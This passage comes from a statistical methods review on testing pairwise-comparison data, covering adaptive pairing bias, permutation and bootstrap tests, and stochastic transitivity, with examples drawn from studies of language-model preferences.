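Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell answers that software can use moderate adaptivity and keep most of the benefit. A calculation suggests the benefit may be small. With a standard deviation of 1.9, a randomly chosen pair gives about 50% as much information on average as a perfectly matched pair. A pair with a true gap of 1.5 logits gives about 60%, and one with a gap of 2.5 logits gives only 28%. Pairing at the upper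 end of the recommended range could therefore be less efficient than random pairing.

Changing the pairing rule does not remove every source of error in SSR. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma note in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* that SSR may also be too high when judges have different underlying standards or when the true scores have a variance below one. A nearly indifferent judge is an example of the second case. A chance baseline matters most for such judges, and SSR is least trustworthy for them.

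### Corrections to the estimation method

Hamilton and Tawn trace part of the inflation to how analysts estimate the scores. They show that the likelihood depends on the scores in the same way whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively, so a fitting program gives the same scores for the same responses under either rule. The bias arises because adaptive pairing makes data sets with extreme scores more common. For example, when two strong items meet, one must win, and its score rises sharply because it beat a strong opponent.

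One study simulated 100 items over 20 rounds with a true standard deviation of 2, using random pairs and Swiss pairs. It ran 1,000 simulated assessments for each setting. Four ways of penalizing extreme scores all worked well with random pairs, but only one of them gave about the right standard deviation with Swiss pairs.

Hamilton and Tawn then reanalyzed the essay trial. The table lists the standard deviation of the fitted scores, in logits, for several of the methods.

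| Method | Adaptive part | Random part | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Penalty based on each item's win rate | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Invented results against an average item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Invented results against every item, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Invented results against every item, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The combined data have 31 comparisons per essay, and all the methods give roughly the same result for them. Fitting the adaptive part without a penalty inflates the standard deviation by a factor of three, and so the variance by a factor of nine. This explains why SSR in the original analysis was higher for the adaptive part alone than for all the data together. The random part has no unpenalized value because eight essays won or lost every comparison.

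The penalty in the second row is the usual one in this field. It pulls an item's score toward the average in proportion to how far the item's win rate is from one half. Adaptive pairing keeps most win rates near one half even when scores are extreme, so this penalty has very little effect. The method in the last two rows gives each item α/(n − 1) extra wins and losses against every other item, including those it was never compared with. These added results directly limit the distance between the top and the bottom of the scale. However, α = 0.5 seems too strong for the random part, so no single setting suits every design.

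Hamilton and Tawn therefore also propose a parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits the scores, uses them to simulate new assessments with the same pairing rule, and refits the scores to each simulated assessment. The average change from the original scores to the refitted ones estimates the bias, which the analyst then subtracts from the original scores. The analyst keeps the original random first round in each simulation but must rerun the pairing rule to choose all later pairs. In tests with 40 simulations per assessment, the correction brought the bias close to zero under both pairing rules. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply the bootstrap to the essay trial because the details of its pairing algorithm were unavailable.

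The bootstrap corrects scores on the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model is true, so it does not test whether the judge has a ranking. The same program gives the fair-coin baseline if the analyst sets all scores to zero before simulating.

### Later guidance on reliability

Adaptive comparative judgement remains in use, and RM Education now owns the software, under the name RM Compare. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* accepts that the inflation was real and says that changes to the algorithm have dealt with it. It cites studies of spoken-language tests in which high SSR coincided with agreement between split halves and agreement with expert ratings. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but these checks are the right kind because they do not depend on the SSR formula.

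The same page summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 100 data sets, which found that ten comparisons per item can often be enough and recommended an SSR of 0.8 instead of 0.7 for important decisions. In adaptive sessions, an SSR of 0.8 does not rule out chance, since random data passed that threshold in Bramley's simulations. Ten comparisons per item is fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch required before trusting SSR.

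*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites evidence that SSR closely matches the agreement between two halves of a group of assessors. It still argues for measures based on the uncertainty of each item's rank. These would be more informative for ranking, but they also need a simulated baseline if their calculation doesn't account for how the pairs were chosen.

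### Statistics that keep their chance baseline

When the answers are coin flips, accuracy on separately drawn random pairs averages 50%, however the pairs used for fitting were chosen. Mazeika and colleagues evaluate their models on randomly sampled held-out pairs, so adaptive selection does not explain the 92.0% accuracy they report for GPT-4o.

The analyst should draw the test pairs before adaptive selection begins, because the pairs left over at the end include too few close ones. Testing on those leftover pairs could raise accuracy by up to about two percentage points in the example of a Bradley-Terry judge with a standard deviation of 2, but it would make no difference for coin flips.

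Cross-validation on adaptively chosen pairs can give accuracy well above 50% even when every outcome is a coin flip. In the three-round example, the analyst can remove any one of the 12 flips and refit to the other 11 without changing the scores, because they already reproduce the remaining flips exactly. The scores then predict the removed flip correctly, so leave-one-out accuracy is 100%. A's first-round win over B determined which opponents A met next, so the remaining data still contain information about that win after it is removed. On the 500-item design with one flip per pair, the least-squares approximation gives a leave-one-out accuracy of up to about 64%.

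Flips in the last batch are an exception, because they came too late to affect the choice of pairs. Predicting these flips from the other responses gives the right answer half the time on average. An analyst without a separate test set could use the last batch as one, but its pairs are closely matched, so a real ranking would also score low on them.

Choosing pairs adaptively doesn't change the coin-flip baseline for decisiveness, which is 58.8% with 20 responses per pair, because the flips on a pair come after the pair is selected. A judge with real preferences is less decisive on adaptively chosen pairs than on random ones.

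In-sample accuracy, variance explained, log-likelihood, the spread of the scores and SSR all need a baseline that repeats the adaptive selection of pairs. For the 500-item design, each simulation starts with a new random graph and takes about 18 fits, but it doesn't require asking the judge any more questions. Shuffling the responses on the original graph doesn't give a valid baseline for these measures, because the shuffled responses would have led to different pairs.

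## Permutation and label-shuffling tests

If the analyst fixed the pairs in advance, the judge's own responses can supply the chance baseline. A permutation test shuffles the responses in a way that would not change their distribution if the null model were true, then compares the fit to the real data with the fits to the shuffled data. It works for any statistic and requires no assumption about the shape of the graph or the penalty on the scores.

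### The procedure and its p-value

1. Choose a statistic, such as variance explained or cross-entropy.
2. Fit the model to the real data and record the statistic.
3. Shuffle the responses in a way the null model allows. Under that model, every shuffled data set must be as likely as the real one.
4. Refit the whole model to the shuffled data and record the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, and count the number b of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data.
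6. Report p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

Refitting matters because the real scores were fitted to the real responses. Suppose the judge decides each of the 8,965 pairs in the 500-item design by a coin flip. The fitted scores match about 59.6% of those flips. If the analyst kept the same scores and compared them with shuffled flips, accuracy would average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the 59.6% from random responses would appear to be 18 standard deviations above chance. Refitting makes the comparison fair by fitting new scores to each shuffled data set, just as the original scores were fitted to the real one. It has to include every step that used the responses, such as choosing a penalty or dropping ties.

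Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula (b + 1)/(B + 1) adds one to both counts. If the null model is true, the real data set is one more draw from the same distribution as the B shuffled ones. Its statistic is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to B + 1, so it ranks in the top b + 1 with probability (b + 1)/(B + 1). The uncorrected fraction b/B is too small, and it equals zero with probability 1/(B + 1) even when the null model is true. With 100 shuffles, rejecting whenever b/B is at most 0.05 gives a false positive rate of 5.9%, while the corrected formula gives 5.0%.

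The difference can matter a lot when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and no correction for multiple testing can raise a p-value of zero.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if no two shuffles are equivalent to each other or to the real data. Random shuffles can repeat, which makes the formula slightly conservative. The effect is negligible on large graphs, and on tiny ones the analyst can list every shuffle instead.

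### Removing all structure or only some of it

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes two tests for classifiers, programs that sort examples into classes. The first shuffles the class labels across all examples. If the classifier does as well on shuffled labels, it has found no real link between the examples and their classes. The second keeps the labels and shuffles each feature separately among examples of the same class. This removes any relationship between features without changing how well each one predicts the class, so the test shows whether the classifier was using such relationships.

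Choice data need both a full and a restricted shuffle. The full shuffle removes every link between choices and items to test for any structure at all. To test for a particular pattern, the restricted shuffle removes only that pattern and leaves a known one in place.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) shows how far the null value can be from 50%. The study used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. Language models compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A logistic regression predicted held-out choices from the version's place in the order and which statement it was compared with. The study measured predictive success by AUC, the probability that the regression gives a higher prediction to a trial in which the language model chose the version than to one in which it did not. Predictions unrelated to the choices give an AUC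 of 50%.

Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the versions' places in the order 200 times for each outcome, refitting the regression each time. The AUC averaged 66.4% after shuffling, compared with 91.8% for the real data. The shuffled average was above 50% because some fixed statements are easier to beat than others, and shuffling did not change that. Using 50% as the baseline would therefore have attributed the effect of differences between the statements to the order of the versions.

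Their p-values are plain fractions, so they can be zero, and a p-value of zero passes any correction for multiple testing. For a language model with no real effect on any of the 100 outcomes, at least one outcome would get a p-value of zero about 39% of the time, assuming independent tests. This hardly affects their conclusion, because about 95% of the outcomes pass. Chawla and colleagues also use a plain fraction, from 1,000 simulated data sets.

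*UtilityBench* (2026) compares human and language-model judgments of how serious various errors are. Its restricted shuffle moves the models' scores only among records from the same source and class of question. None of 9,999 shuffles reached the observed correlation, so the corrected formula gives a p-value of 1/10,000. Differences between these groups therefore don't explain the agreement alone.

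The same method can test the tiered null if the analyst randomly flips only the responses on pairs within a tier. The results between tiers don't change, so the fit stays high after every shuffle, and a small p-value is evidence of an order within the tiers. The tiers must come from other data, because sorting items by the same responses also constrains the results within each tier.

### What each shuffle keeps and destroys

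The last column of the table gives the average log-likelihood gain after shuffling for a judge who answers all 20 questions on a pair identically. These averages are for the 500-item design, with pairs fixed in advance and both presentation orders used equally often.

| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys | Average gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip each response separately | Pairs and number of responses | Consistency and ranking | 250 |
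| Flip all responses on a pair together | How lopsided each pair is | The pattern of directions | 5,000 |
| Move observed shares between pairs, then flip each pair at random | The overall mix of lopsided and even pairs | Which pairs are lopsided, and the pattern of directions | 5,000 |
| Shuffle the answers "first" and "second" across all questions | The rate of choosing the first option | Consistency and ranking | 250 |
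| Reassign item names throughout the data | Every pattern of choices | The link between scores and what the items are | Same as the real data |

**Flipping single responses** recreates the fair-coin null. Any consistent judge will beat it on log-likelihood, with or without a ranking.

**Flipping whole pairs** is the better test for a ranking. For each pair, a coin flip determines whether to swap the two items in all 20 responses, so a 17–3 split either stays 17–3 or becomes 3–17. If the answers are unanimous, the flipped data look like those of a judge with a fixed random preference for each pair. Variance explained in the flipped data averages close to the fitted share, however decisive the judge is. A small p-value means the directions of different pairs fit together better than chance, but items that fall into two tiers, or a preference for longer descriptions, could also produce one.

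**Moving shares between pairs** can miss a strong pattern in the data. Suppose the program always lists the lower-numbered item first and the judge always picks it. Every share is then 1, so moving the shares changes nothing and the p-value is 1, even though the data follow the item numbers perfectly. The extra random flip solves this problem. The analyst should also exchange shares only between pairs with the same number of responses, because a share based on two responses is much noisier than one based on 20.

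Keeping the rate of first choices matters most when each pair appears in only one order. If a judge ignores the items and picks the first option 70% of the time, and the program uses one randomly chosen order for all 20 questions on a pair, the expected gain is about 1,000 nats. In a test that flips single responses, this would look like overwhelming evidence against chance. Shuffling the answers "first" and "second" across questions gives the right baseline. If each order is instead used for ten of the questions, the bias largely cancels and the expected gain is about 210 nats, slightly below the coin-flip value.

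Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, shuffle responses to remove any advantage of position, such as playing at home in cricket, while keeping each pair's overall result. They pool the responses from both orders of a pair and redistribute them at random between the two orders.

Their second shuffle reverses every response in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so each item keeps its number of wins. Under a Bradley-Terry model, all sets of responses with the same pairs and the same wins per item are equally likely, so this shuffle suits a test whose null hypothesis is the model itself. The test can't use the log-likelihood as its statistic, because the fitted scores and the likelihood depend only on the wins per item, which the shuffle doesn't change.

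### Every flip on a four-item graph

Suppose a judge compares four items in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. The judge follows the ranking A, B, C, D without error, so the winners are A, B, C and A. Flipping whole pairs gives 2⁴ = 16 equally likely outcomes. The table lists the winners of the four pairs in that order, grouped by how many wins point the same way around the ring.

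| Wins along A→B→C→D→A | Winners | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ABCD | 0% |
| 3 | BBCD, ACCD, ABDD, **ABCA** | 75% |
| 2 | BCCD, BBDD, BBCA, ACDD, ACCA, ABDA | 100% |
| 1 | BCDD, BCCA, BBDA, ACDA | 75% |
| 0 | BCDA | 0% |

The average is 75%, the share expected from fitting three free scores to four pairs. The real outcome, in bold, also explains 75%, since least squares cannot reproduce a strict ranking of four items exactly. Fourteen of the 16 outcomes do at least as well, so p = 14/16 = 0.875. There is no need to add the real data to the count because the list already includes it. Even the best possible outcome would have a p-value of 6/16, or 0.375, so no answers on this graph could give significant evidence of a ranking.

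Flipping single responses gives a very different result for the same judge. With 20 identical answers on each pair, there are 2⁸⁰ possible outcomes. Only the 14 outcomes that are unanimous on every pair and contain no cycle match the real data's cross-entropy of zero, so the p-value is about 10⁻²³. The judge is extremely consistent, but the ring gives almost no chance to observe an inconsistent ranking.

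The p-value for a consistent judge falls quickly as items and pairs are added. If the judge compares every pair and follows a strict ranking, flipping whole pairs gives a p-value of 0.375 for four items, 0.12 for five and 0.022 for six.

### Reassigning names

Shuffling the names of the 500 items consistently throughout the data does not change the best log-likelihood, accuracy or variance explained of a model with one free score per item. If "kayak" becomes "bicycle", every response about the kayak becomes a response about the bicycle, and the model can give the bicycle the score that the kayak had. The same is true for every other item, so each response has the same fitted probability as before. This holds whether the model uses equal or item-specific variances.

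Every shuffle therefore gives the same fit as the real data, so the p-value for the fit is 1 whether the judge has a perfect ranking or chooses at random. Shuffling the names is useful only for testing statistics that involve the items' properties, such as the correlation between the scores and the length of the descriptions, or models that calculate scores from those properties. It can test such models because it breaks the connection they rely on.

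Shuffling names separately for each comparison or task is a different test, because it changes the fit. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 language models by the performance of the code they write. To test the ranking, it shuffles which model is credited with each solution, refits a Bradley-Terry model 1,000 times, and compares the spread of the fitted strengths. After shuffling, one model's name can be attached to solutions by several models, so consistent differences between models disappear.

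### Random hidden rankings in "Bouba Beats Kiki"

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between numbers, people's names and fictional cities, and used random rankings to test what their choices reflect. The title refers to the tendency to associate soft-sounding made-up words like "bouba" with round shapes and sharp-sounding ones like "kiki" with spiky shapes.

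Each set had about 200 items, arranged in one random ring so that every item appeared in two pairs. The models answered 50 differently worded questions about each pair in both orders, for about 20,000 comparisons per set. For each feature, such as being the higher number, Blumer and colleagues calculated how often the item with that feature won.

They then shuffled the list of items 25,000 times. They treated each shuffled list as a hidden ranking, used it to decide the same pairs, and recorded every feature's win rate. The results show what win rates to expect from a judge with a firm ranking unrelated to the feature.

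This distribution is slightly wider than the one for coin flips because neighboring pairs in the ring share an item, and an item near the top of the hidden ranking tends to win both of its comparisons. For a feature that puts all 200 items in order, such as size, the standard deviation is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for independent flips. About 95% of random rankings give a win rate between 42% and 58%.

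The higher number won 70% to 79% of the time across five language models, far outside this range. The evidence for soft sounds in people's names is weaker. Names with a higher share of soft sounds won 53% to 62% of the time, but they also won 58% of the time in one of three random rankings that Blumer and colleagues print for comparison. They tested 183 combinations of model and feature, so about nine would fall outside their 95% ranges by chance.

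Under the hidden rankings, every pair gets a unanimous answer, but a real model's answers are often divided, which tends to narrow its chance distribution. Shuffling the features among the items while keeping the real responses would account for this.

The test calibrates a feature's win rate but not the fit of a ranking. Each simulated judge has a perfect ranking, so its accuracy is 100% in every simulation. The ring could not test for a ranking anyway, because its fitted share is 99.5%.

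To measure consistency, Blumer and colleagues took an older data set with every pair compared in both orders and searched for the ranking that contradicted the fewest choices. After a majority vote across the 50 wordings, the best ranking contradicted 7% of choices for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. Their baseline was 50 graphs of the same comparisons with winners chosen at random, and the choices made under each wording were more consistent than those in the random graphs. This second baseline does test for a ranking, because choosing winners at random removes it.

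### Rerunning the selection of pairs

No shuffle that flips or moves responses is exact when earlier responses determined later pairs, because the shuffled responses would have led to a different graph. On the 500-item design, shuffled coin flips explain 5.6% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the original flips might explain 19%. Even if the original flips explained only 10%, nearly every study of a random judge would get the smallest possible p-value.

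Nair and Janson explain in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) that such data are not exchangeable, meaning that rearranging them changes their probability. Makur and Singh assume a graph that does not depend on the outcomes. Similarly, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) proves that one may shuffle rankings between two groups of judges, but only if the items in each ranking are drawn independently of the others.

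The remedy is to repeat the entire study with a simulated judge who has no ranking:

```
observed = statistic from the real study
b = 0

repeat B times:
    data = empty
    pairs = a new random starting graph

    loop:
        for each pair in pairs:
            add k answers from the random responder to data
        model = fit all of data
        if data contains the planned number of pairs:
            leave the loop
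        pairs = apply the selection rule to model and data

    simulated = statistic from model and data
    if simulated is at least as good as observed:
        b = b + 1

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)
```

The null model depends on how the random responder answers. It can flip a separate coin for each answer, or flip one coin per pair and repeat the result k times. A useful compromise is to draw a split such as 17–3 from the real data and choose at random which item it favors. If the real study used pseudolabels or a random set of test pairs, each simulation must do so too. For the 500-item design, 999 simulations require about 18,000 fits.

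Ham and Qiu (2022) prove in *Hypothesis Testing in Adaptively Sampled Data* that a related method gives valid p-values. It keeps the recorded responses in their original order and reruns only the random selection rule. For pairwise choices, the analyst would record how often the first-listed item won each comparison, draw a new starting graph, and attach the recorded results to the new pairs in sequence. This requires no assumption about how often a random judge picks the first option or repeats an answer. However, Nair and Janson point out that the method has no power if the selection rule is deterministic, because every rerun then reproduces the original study. Mazeika and colleagues' rule includes random draws, so it avoids this problem.

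*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits an equal-variance Thurstonian model to 12,500 adaptively chosen comparisons of 500 items. It measures coherence on a scale meant to run from 0 for an ambivalent model to 1 for one with a stable ranking. The study resamples the items 1,000 times and refits the model, which shows how much the result depends on the particular items but reuses pairs chosen partly from the original responses. The study could simulate a random responder, which would show how far above 0 a judge without a ranking scores.

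### From a p-value to an effect size

A small p-value shows that the choices depend on the items in some way that the shuffle removed, but that dependence may be weak. On the 500-item design with pairs fixed in advance, a fit that explains only 6.5% of the variance is three standard deviations above the coin-flip average, with a p-value of about 0.001. Running more shuffles makes the p-value more precise but doesn't show how strong the dependence is.

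A better summary is the distance from the null value as a share of the distance to the attainable limit, which the judge's own inconsistency sets:

effect size = (observed − null) / (limit − null)

The observed accuracy, the chance baseline and the upper limit should all refer to held-out data, because in-sample fit can exceed the limit. If a judge splits 70–30 on every pair, the limit on accuracy in predicting the majority of 20 responses is 97%. A held-out accuracy of 80% is then (80 − 50)/(97 − 50), or 64%, of the possible improvement over chance.

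When a study does not report the limit, assuming a limit of 100% gives a minimum effect size. Mazeika and colleagues report 92.0% for GPT-4o, which corresponds to an effect size of at least 84%. Ajayi and colleagues report an AUC of 91.8%, but its null value is 66.4%, so the minimum effect size is lower, at 76%.

The observed, null and limiting values should appear alongside the ratio. If a judge always prefers items in the upper half to items in the lower half but chooses at random within each half, held-out accuracy and its limit are both 75%, so the effect size is 100%. The scores capture everything predictable about this judge's choices, but that is only which half each item is in.

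## Tests that ask how good the fit would be if a single ranking were true

A fit can be far better than chance and still worse than it would be if the model were correct. Suppose a judge ranks 500 outcomes but consistently chooses against that ranking on a thousand pairs. The model would still fit these choices much better than coin flips, although no single set of scores could reproduce them all. Detecting the exceptions requires comparing this fit with the one the model would reach on data simulated from the model itself.

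### The parametric bootstrap

Hamilton and Tawn used a parametric bootstrap to correct inflated scores. The same simulation can test the fit:

1. Fit the model to the real responses and record a statistic.
2. For each compared pair, simulate as many responses as the judge gave, using the fitted probability.
3. Refit the model to the simulated responses, with the same penalty, and record the statistic again.
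4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number b of simulated data sets that fit at least as badly as the real one.
5. Report p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

A small p-value in this test is evidence against the model rather than against chance. If earlier responses determined which pairs were compared later, step 2 must also include rerunning the rule that selected the pairs.

The raw log-likelihood does not work as the test statistic because it would look ordinary for any judge. A Bradley-Terry fit matches every item's expected wins to its actual wins, so its log-likelihood equals the average log-likelihood of the same scores on data simulated from them. Refitting the model to each simulated dataset raises that average by about half a nat per free score. On the five-item graph from the first worked example, the real log-likelihood is −56.9, well within the range of the simulated values, which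 average about −54.9 with a standard deviation of 4.5.

The deviance does work as a test of fit. It is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of a model with a free probability for every pair and that of the fitted model. For the five-item data, the first log-likelihood is −51.9 and the deviance is 10.0. The graph has one independent loop, so if the fitted model were true, the deviance would average about 1 and would reach 10 only about 0.2% of the time. These data are therefore strong evidence against a Bradley-Terry model.

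The standard textbook test compares the deviance with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per independent loop, but this is unreliable for the 500-item design. Twenty coin flips on a pair add 1.027 to the deviance on average instead of 1. Over 8,965 pairs the excess comes to about 240, nearly two standard deviations of the chi-squared distribution. A test meant to reject a true model 5% of the time would therefore reject the Bradley-Terry model more than half the time on coin flips, even though they follow that model exactly. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes a similar failure when many people judge every pair and most of the possible answer patterns never occur. In both cases, analysts can simulate the reference distribution instead of using chi-squared.

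When each pair has only one response, the deviance is not a useful test of fit, even with simulation. The model with a free probability for each pair fits perfectly, so the deviance is just −2 times the ranking model's log-likelihood.

### Placing a fit between the two reference points

Variance explained is easier to interpret than the deviance because it has a natural scale. Let S be the average squared distance of the fitted probabilities from one half, and N the average noise variance of the observed shares that those probabilities imply. If the fit were true, the in-sample variance explained would be about

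(S + hN) / (S + N)

where h is the fitted share. The table applies this to two judges on the 500-item design, with pairs fixed in advance and 20 responses per pair. The judge with exceptions is hypothetical, with observed shares that typically lie 0.32 from one half. The five-item value comes from a direct calculation for its single loop.

| Data | Chance value | Observed | Value if the fit were true |
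|---|---|---|---|
| Five-item graph | 80% | 76% | 97% |
| Fixed random preferences | 5.6% | 5.6% | 57% |
| A ranking with many firm exceptions | 5.6% | 60% | 87% |

The fit for the judge with exceptions is about two-thirds of the way from the chance value to the upper value, while the fit for fixed random preferences is at the chance value.

For fixed random preferences, the split-half limit is 100%, but the bootstrap's upper value is only 57%. The fitted probabilities are close to one half, so the simulated judge is much less decisive than the real one. A poor fit therefore lowers the bootstrap's upper value, which makes the split-half limit a useful second check.

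Data that pass this test still need to be compared with chance. Coin flips pass it because they follow a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores. A tiered judge passes it too.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

A bootstrap from a Bradley-Terry fit tests the ranking and the logistic curve together, so a judge with a single ranking could fail because the true curve has a different shape. Inequalities that hold for every curve avoid this problem. Suppose a judge chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time. Cattelan defines three conditions on the choice between A and C:

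- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** the judge chooses A over C at least half the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** the judge chooses A over C at least as often as in the less decisive of the other two pairs.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** the judge chooses A over C at least as often as in the more decisive of the other two pairs.

The Bradley-Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models satisfy strong transitivity because the gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, notes that when every pair has been compared, strong transitivity conversely implies that each probability depends only on where the two items lie on one scale.

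If the three probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the weak condition holds by chance 75% of the time, the moderate one 50% and the strong one 25%.

### Seven language models on four tasks

Chawla and colleagues used the strong condition to test seven language models with downloadable weights. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs. The two factual tasks were to choose the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. The other two were to choose the funnier joke and, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice.

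For each model and task, Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by average win rate. For every three items i, j and k in this order, they calculated the shortfall

max(pij, pjk) − pik

where pij is the share of responses that chose i over j. They counted negative values as zero and averaged over all 19,600 triples to get the strong stochastic transitivity deficit.

Sampling noise produces some deficit even for a judge with a perfect ranking, so they needed a null model. They adapted one from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024). It uses isotonic regression, which finds the curve closest to the data among curves that never decrease. The curve gives the probability of choosing one item over another as a function of the difference in their average win rates, and it equals one half when the difference is zero. They simulated 1,000 data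 sets from these probabilities, with as many responses for each pair as in the real data, and calculated the deficit for each data set.

The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Pooling answers across four wordings and two presentation orders could have created such cycles, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations. The excess over the simulated average remained, with a median across the eight ranging from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

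One proposal is that each response follows one of several rankings, chosen at random with fixed weights. Such a mixture can produce cycles even if every ranking is consistent. In a five-fold test on held-out pairs, a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models had a squared error no higher than that of a single model in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine. Because the pairs were held out, extra parameters alone cannot explain these gains.

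The transitivity violations are more widespread than the evidence for mixtures. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking, but all eight still had excess violations, with medians from 0.011 to 0.077. Something other than a mixture of rankings probably contributes to the violations.

### Unequal noise can break strong transitivity

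One candidate is noise that differs between items. Strong transitivity follows from a single ranking only if the noise is equally large for every item. Consider three items in a Thurstonian model with independent utilities:

| Item | Mean utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 8.5 |

The choice probabilities are

P(A over B) = Φ(1/1) = 0.84

P(B over C) = Φ(0.5/3) = 0.57

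P(A over C) = Φ(1.5/3) = 0.69

Strong transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.84, so the shortfall is 0.15. The model still has a single ranking by mean utility, with A above B and B above C. The shortfall arises because the judge's opinion of C varies a lot, which makes every comparison with C less predictable.

Chawla and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with identically distributed noise, so this example doesn't contradict it. But their test therefore does not reject the model in *Utility Engineering*, which has item-specific variances. Thurstone treated equal variances as an assumption to check, and *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* offers a criterion for deciding whether to make it. In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison relaxed the assumptions of the equal-variance model to get 42 others and found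 that stochastic transitivity can fail in most of them.

Item-specific variances do guarantee the moderate condition. He and Natenzon (2023) prove that this condition holds exactly when each probability is an increasing function of the utility difference divided by a distance between the items. A distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third item is never shorter than going directly. The Thurstonian denominator √(σx² + σy²) satisfies it, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists probit models, which use the same normal curve, among the special cases. In the example, 0.69 is above 0.57, as the moderate condition requires.

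One of the clearest cases in Chawla and colleagues' data may be of this kind. In the city task, one of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver 41st, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. A single ranking with a very large variance for Denver might explain much of this, but the held-out test can't determine whether it does, because it compared the mixture only with Bradley-Terry models. An analyst could add the item-specific model to that comparison, or simulate data from that model and check whether the resulting deficits are as large as the real ones.

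Some patterns can separate the explanations. Si discusses three cases, each with a different set of probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C:

- **0.84, 0.58 and 0.61** are the shares from an experiment with KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks. They violate only the strong condition. A population of people with different fixed rankings could produce them, and so could unequal noise.
- **2/3, 2/3 and 1/3** violate even the weak condition. Three equally common rankings can produce them, but a single ranking by mean utility cannot.
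- **0.9, 0.9 and 0.6** cannot come from a mixture of rankings, because at least 80% of the mixture would have to place A above C. They require some pairs to be harder to compare than others. Independent utilities with item-specific variances can't produce them either, since drawing one utility for each item also gives a ranking.

Violations of the moderate condition would therefore be better evidence against the item-specific model than violations of the strong one. However, the moderate condition is too permissive to supply a null model by itself, so the analyst still needs a specific model to simulate from. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, show that assuming only moderate or weak transitivity does not allow meaningful estimates of the pair probabilities.

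Whether human judges pass can also depend on how much error the test allows. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with each person having a single transitive preference and choosing with some error, but a version of the model with tighter limits on the error rates performed poorly.

### Average win rates on a sparse graph

The isotonic null uses average win rates in place of scores, which works best when every pair has been compared and the scores are close together. If the scores are spread out, win rates bunch up near 0 and 1, so the same difference in win rate can represent different gaps in score. For example, if a Bradley-Terry judge's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a win-rate difference of 15 points means a choice probability of about 73% just above the middle of the ranking, but about 86% near the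 top. The isotonic curve has to give both pairs the same probability. Running the test on simulated Bradley-Terry data with a similar spread would show whether this causes false rejections.

On a sparse graph, an item's win rate also depends on which opponents it is paired with. In the 500-item design, an item in the exact middle of a perfect ranking should win half its comparisons. With 36 random opponents, its win rate has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, even if the judge makes no errors. Adaptive pairing makes the problem worse because it keeps even the best items' win rates close to one half.

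Fitted scores adjust for the strength of opponents, so an analyst could run the isotonic regression on differences in fitted score instead. Computing the deficit would still require triples in which the judge compared all three pairs, and on a random graph of this size only about 0.04% of triples qualify.

### A test that works on any fixed graph

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test that doesn't need triples. A generalized Thurstone model gives each item i a score wi and sets the probability of choosing i over j to F(wi − wj). The analyst chooses the curve F in advance. The Bradley-Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models are generalized Thurstone models, but a model with item-specific variances is not.

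The test divides the responses on each pair into two halves and fits the scores to one of them. If the other half has k responses, of which z favor the first item, and the fitted probability is f, the pair contributes

z(z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + f² − 2fz/k

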